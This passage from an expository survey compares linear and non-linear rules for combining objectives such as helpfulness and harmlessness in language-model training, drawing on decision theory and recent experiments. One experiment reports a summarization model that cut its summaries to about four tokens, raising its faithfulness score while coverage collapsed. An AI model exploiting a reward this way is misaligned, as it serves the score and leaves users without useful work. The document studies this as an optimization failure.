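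Skalse and Abate use the same discount factor for every objective. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what happens when the factors differ. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, so it matters mostly now. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

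| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He adds dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match its preferences tomorrow. Together with the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, this forces the overall discount factor to equal that of every objective with non-zero weight, which is impossible if those objectives have different discount factors.

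He solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 0.9·3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

The formula is still a weighted sum, but the weight gradually shifts toward the patient objective. After ten steps, work has more than 350 times the weight of play. Pitis worries that this lets the first decision-maker control the distant future, and proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. In one example, an agent comes to value occasional breaks. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged from the start, this is worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.20 for playing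 once and then working forever.

None of this matters when a language model receives one score for a whole response, because there is only one step. It could matter for an agent working on a long task, if one objective rewards quick results and another rewards a system that is easy to maintain.

### Both qualities in the same response

The argument for a sum also has a problem that doesn't involve time. Suppose a user asks a question that touches on something dangerous, and each possible response either has or lacks each quality:

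| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 |
| C: refusal | 0 | 1 |
| G: full and safe answer | 1 | 1 |
| N: useless and dangerous answer | 0 | 0 |

A coin flip between G and N and a coin flip between A and C both average 0.5 on each objective, so Pareto indifference requires the developer to be indifferent between them. But a developer who wants a response to be both helpful and harmless has a good reason to prefer the flip between G and N, because it produces such a response half the time and the flip between A and C never does.

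This preference can be rational. A developer who gives G a utility of 1 and the other three responses a utility of 0 satisfies all four VNM axioms and ranks lotteries by their chance of G. The preference violates only the Pareto condition, and the main reason for accepting that condition does not carry over from people to objectives. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, it is hard to see on whose behalf the collective could prefer one. Objectives have no interests, so a developer who cares how they combine isn't overruling anyone.

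The Pareto condition for people can require a developer to violate the Pareto condition for objectives. If all users want both qualities in the same response, they all prefer the flip between G and N. A collective that respects this unanimous preference can't be indifferent between the flips, so its utility can't be a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, though it can still be a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

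How far a developer departs from a sum is measurable. Set the utility of N at 0 and the utility of G at 1, and let a and c be the utilities of A and C. With h and s for the helpfulness and harmlessness of a response, each 0 or 1, the developer's utility is

u = a·h + c·s + (1 − a − c)·h·s.

This is a weighted sum only if a and c add up to 1. Otherwise a product term remains. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.6, for example, its coefficient is 0.3. Standard gambles would reveal both a and c. Decision analysts call the condition for a weighted sum "additive independence". In their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treat it as something to check with the decision-maker, using coin flips like these.

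The condition is plausible for some pairs of objectives. A developer may well be indifferent between the flips if the user gets the benefit of a response, someone else bears the harm, and neither affects the size of the other. Dangerous instructions do not fit this description, because accurate instructions can do more harm than useless ones.

The product h·s is a single reward, so training can maximize its average. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers only rules that depend on the average of each objective. The two coin flips have the same average helpfulness and the same average harmlessness but different averages of the product.

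### What linear weights cannot select

Now suppose the model can't produce G. It can give the dangerous answer A, the refusal C, or a partial answer B that scores 0.4 on both objectives. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for C and 0.4 for B. One of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects B, even though neither A nor C is better than B on both objectives.

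On a graph with one objective on each axis, B lies below the straight line from A to C. Maximizing a weighted sum amounts to pushing a straight line outwards until it last touches an option, and that option is never B. If B scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line from A to C, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Options that no other option beats on every objective make up the Pareto front, which is called non-convex if it has a dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues for changing the weights during training because fixed weights cannot select options in the dent.

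Randomizing equally between A and C fills the dent, because it averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats B. If only the averages matter, nothing is lost when maximizing the weighted sum rules out B. But each user gets only one of the two responses, so half of them get dangerous details and the other half get a refusal.

Replacing the sum with a non-linear rule doesn't help if the rule is still applied to average scores. MaxMin, for example, ranks the coin flip above B. A developer who wants to favour B has to take the smaller score for each response before averaging.

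| Value | A | B | C | Coin flip between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two average scores | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the smaller score | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A constraint can likewise apply to the average or to each response. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.4, the most helpful policy gives A 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average helpfulness of 0.6. If every response must score at least 0.4 on harmlessness, the best choice is B.

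Between the sum and the worst-case rule lies smooth Tchebycheff scalarization. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it as

−μ·log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·(zᵢ − rᵢ)/μ),

where zᵢ is an ideal score for objective i and rᵢ is the score achieved. When μ is close to 0, only the largest weighted shortfall counts. When μ is large, the rule ranks options as the weighted sum does. With equal weights and ideal scores of 1, it ranks B above A and C if μ is below about 0.61. Applied to averages, though, it would still rank the coin flip above B.

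### Transforming the scores before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. They call a response good on some property if raters would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response. They add up the logarithms:

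u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgements on different properties are independent for a given response, u is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them. Independence can fail, for instance if one misreading of the response affects several judgements.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each response's raw scores relative to the references add up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The balanced response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, and the other has a 45% chance. With a KL penalty strength of 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 1.8.

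The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an already good response. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times more likely relative to the other response under raw scores, but only 1.01 times more likely under transformed scores.

Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared their sum of transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better at every strength of KL penalty and also in best-of-N sampling, which involves no difficult optimization that could confound the comparison. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. The measure of success favours a method designed to satisfy both properties, but a developer who wants both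 would use the same measure.

This non-linear method would conflict with Harsanyi's theorem if the raw scores were VNM utilities. Pitis explains that the theorem rules out a curved transformation only when the numbers are VNM utilities both for the objectives and for the overall preference. Wang and colleagues deny that Bradley–Terry scores are automatically utilities. If the transformed scores are the right utilities for the objectives, the theorem implies that they should be added. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether or how a developer should transform the scores before adding them.

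The transformation also doesn't remove the problem with the two coin flips. If a response that has a quality is judged good on it 99% of the time, and one that lacks it 1% of the time, the average transformed total is log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −4.6, for both flips. Yet the flip between G and N produces a response that is good on both counts 49% of the time, compared with 1% for the flip between A and C. Any method that adds separate functions of the two scores gives both flips the same average total. Wang and colleagues' sum therefore works as a logical "and" for ranking single responses, but not for ranking lotteries. A developer who wanted to maximize the chance of a response that is good on both counts would average the product of the probabilities, without taking the logarithm.

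Other transformations come from social choice theory. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate a reward model for each person and combine the models with a family of rules based on six axioms. Pitis describes a theorem of this kind, in which the rule raises each value to a power p before adding, or takes its logarithm when p is 0. A power of 1 gives the plain sum, and lower powers give more weight to low scores. If we apply the same rule to objectives with p at 0.5, A and C each total 1 and B totals 1.26, so B wins. B wins for any positive p below about 0.76.

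However, this result depends on where zero is. If we add 1 to every score and keep p at 0.5, B loses with a total of 2.37 to A's 2.41. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine that constant, so a developer would first have to fix a zero for each prompt. Wang and colleagues do this with reference responses, and in their experiments the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw score.

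Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, their totals differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. A developer who wants an agent's total reward to flatten out while keeping the same ranking of trajectories therefore has to transform the total itself, because adjusting the reward for each step can't do this.

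### Linear and non-linear rules in experiments

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge scores separately. The table shows average results on six benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto if a response breaks a hard rule | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
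| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Fixed sums clearly beat the veto and the worst-case rule. Focal Reward did even better by moving weight towards criteria that good responses do not yet satisfy. It multiplies each weight by roughly the square of the room for improvement, so a criterion that is 50% satisfied gets 25 times the multiplier of one that is 90% satisfied. The rule is still a weighted sum of the criteria, but the weights change during training.

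These results show which rules are useful for training, but they don't establish which one describes what people want. A worst-case rule rewards improvement only on the weakest criterion, so it may provide less information to learn from. All the methods also converted the combined scores into wins and losses against other responses to the same prompt, so even the fixed sums were not linear rewards in the theorem's sense.

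In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They used nine existing methods, including linear weights, smooth Tchebycheff and a method that enforces constraints, and one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. One Qwen2.5 model ended at 54% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone and at 36% when trained on a linear sum of all three objectives.

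Accuracy also fell with the non-linear methods. On that model, smooth Tchebycheff and the constraint method ended at 44%, at least 10 points below their peaks. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule, since 18 of the 19 such drops involved the two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model, only the linear sum had such a drop, losing 20 points from its peak. Dynamic weighting did not prevent the drop on the Qwen2.5 models either, although *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights.

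Lu and Jiang explain part of the pattern with a formula. A small training step changes the average of objective m by approximately

η·Cov(r_m, total score),

where η is the size of the step and the covariance is over the policy's current responses. An objective improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and helpfulness has 70% of the weight. The covariance between harmlessness and the total is then −0.064, so training starts by making the policy more harmful. The formula covers only single steps, and it did not predict every decline in the experiments.

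One of the declines looks like a failure to require both faithfulness and coverage. With linear weights, a model trained to summarize news articles cut its summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose, but coverage of the articles fell from 0.24 to 0.05. A four-token summary can be useless but contain no false statements, and its faithfulness still counts in full toward the summed reward.

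Outside language models, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested rules for combining objectives on tasks with highly non-convex Pareto fronts. Smooth Tchebycheff covered those fronts most reliably, but it needs an ideal score for each objective, and these scores had to be estimated during training.

### The case for a linear sum

The best argument for linear sums is consistency under risk. MaxMin violates the independence axiom because it prefers the coin flip between A and C to both of its results. A developer who cares only about the average of each objective and accepts the VNM axioms must use a weighted sum. Pitis regards this as a justification for linear scalarization when all objectives have the same discount factor. The argument doesn't rule out scoring each response by the product of its scores, or by the smaller one, and then averaging over responses, because those rules also satisfy independence.

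Linear sums are also easy to work with. Once developers have measured each policy's average score on each objective, they can calculate how any set of weights would rank those policies. If the weights add up to 1, the best policy for the weighted sum under a KL penalty is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the policies trained on each objective alone, with the same starting model and penalty strength. In principle, developers can therefore combine these policies instead of training a new one for every set of weights.

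Finally, adding rewards linearly loses little when policies can be mixed and only averages matter. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the averages achievable by policies that meet a set of safety constraints form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Every efficient policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum, as with Critch's two parties. But those weights may not single it out. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them have the same total, and a slight change in the weights makes either A or C the only optimum. Smooth Tchebycheff avoids this because each efficient combination of averages has a separate set of weights that selects it. In ordinary training, the KL penalty makes this switch gradual. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, helpfulness has 51% of the weight and the penalty strength is 0.1, the trained policy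 gives A only 1.22 times as often as C.
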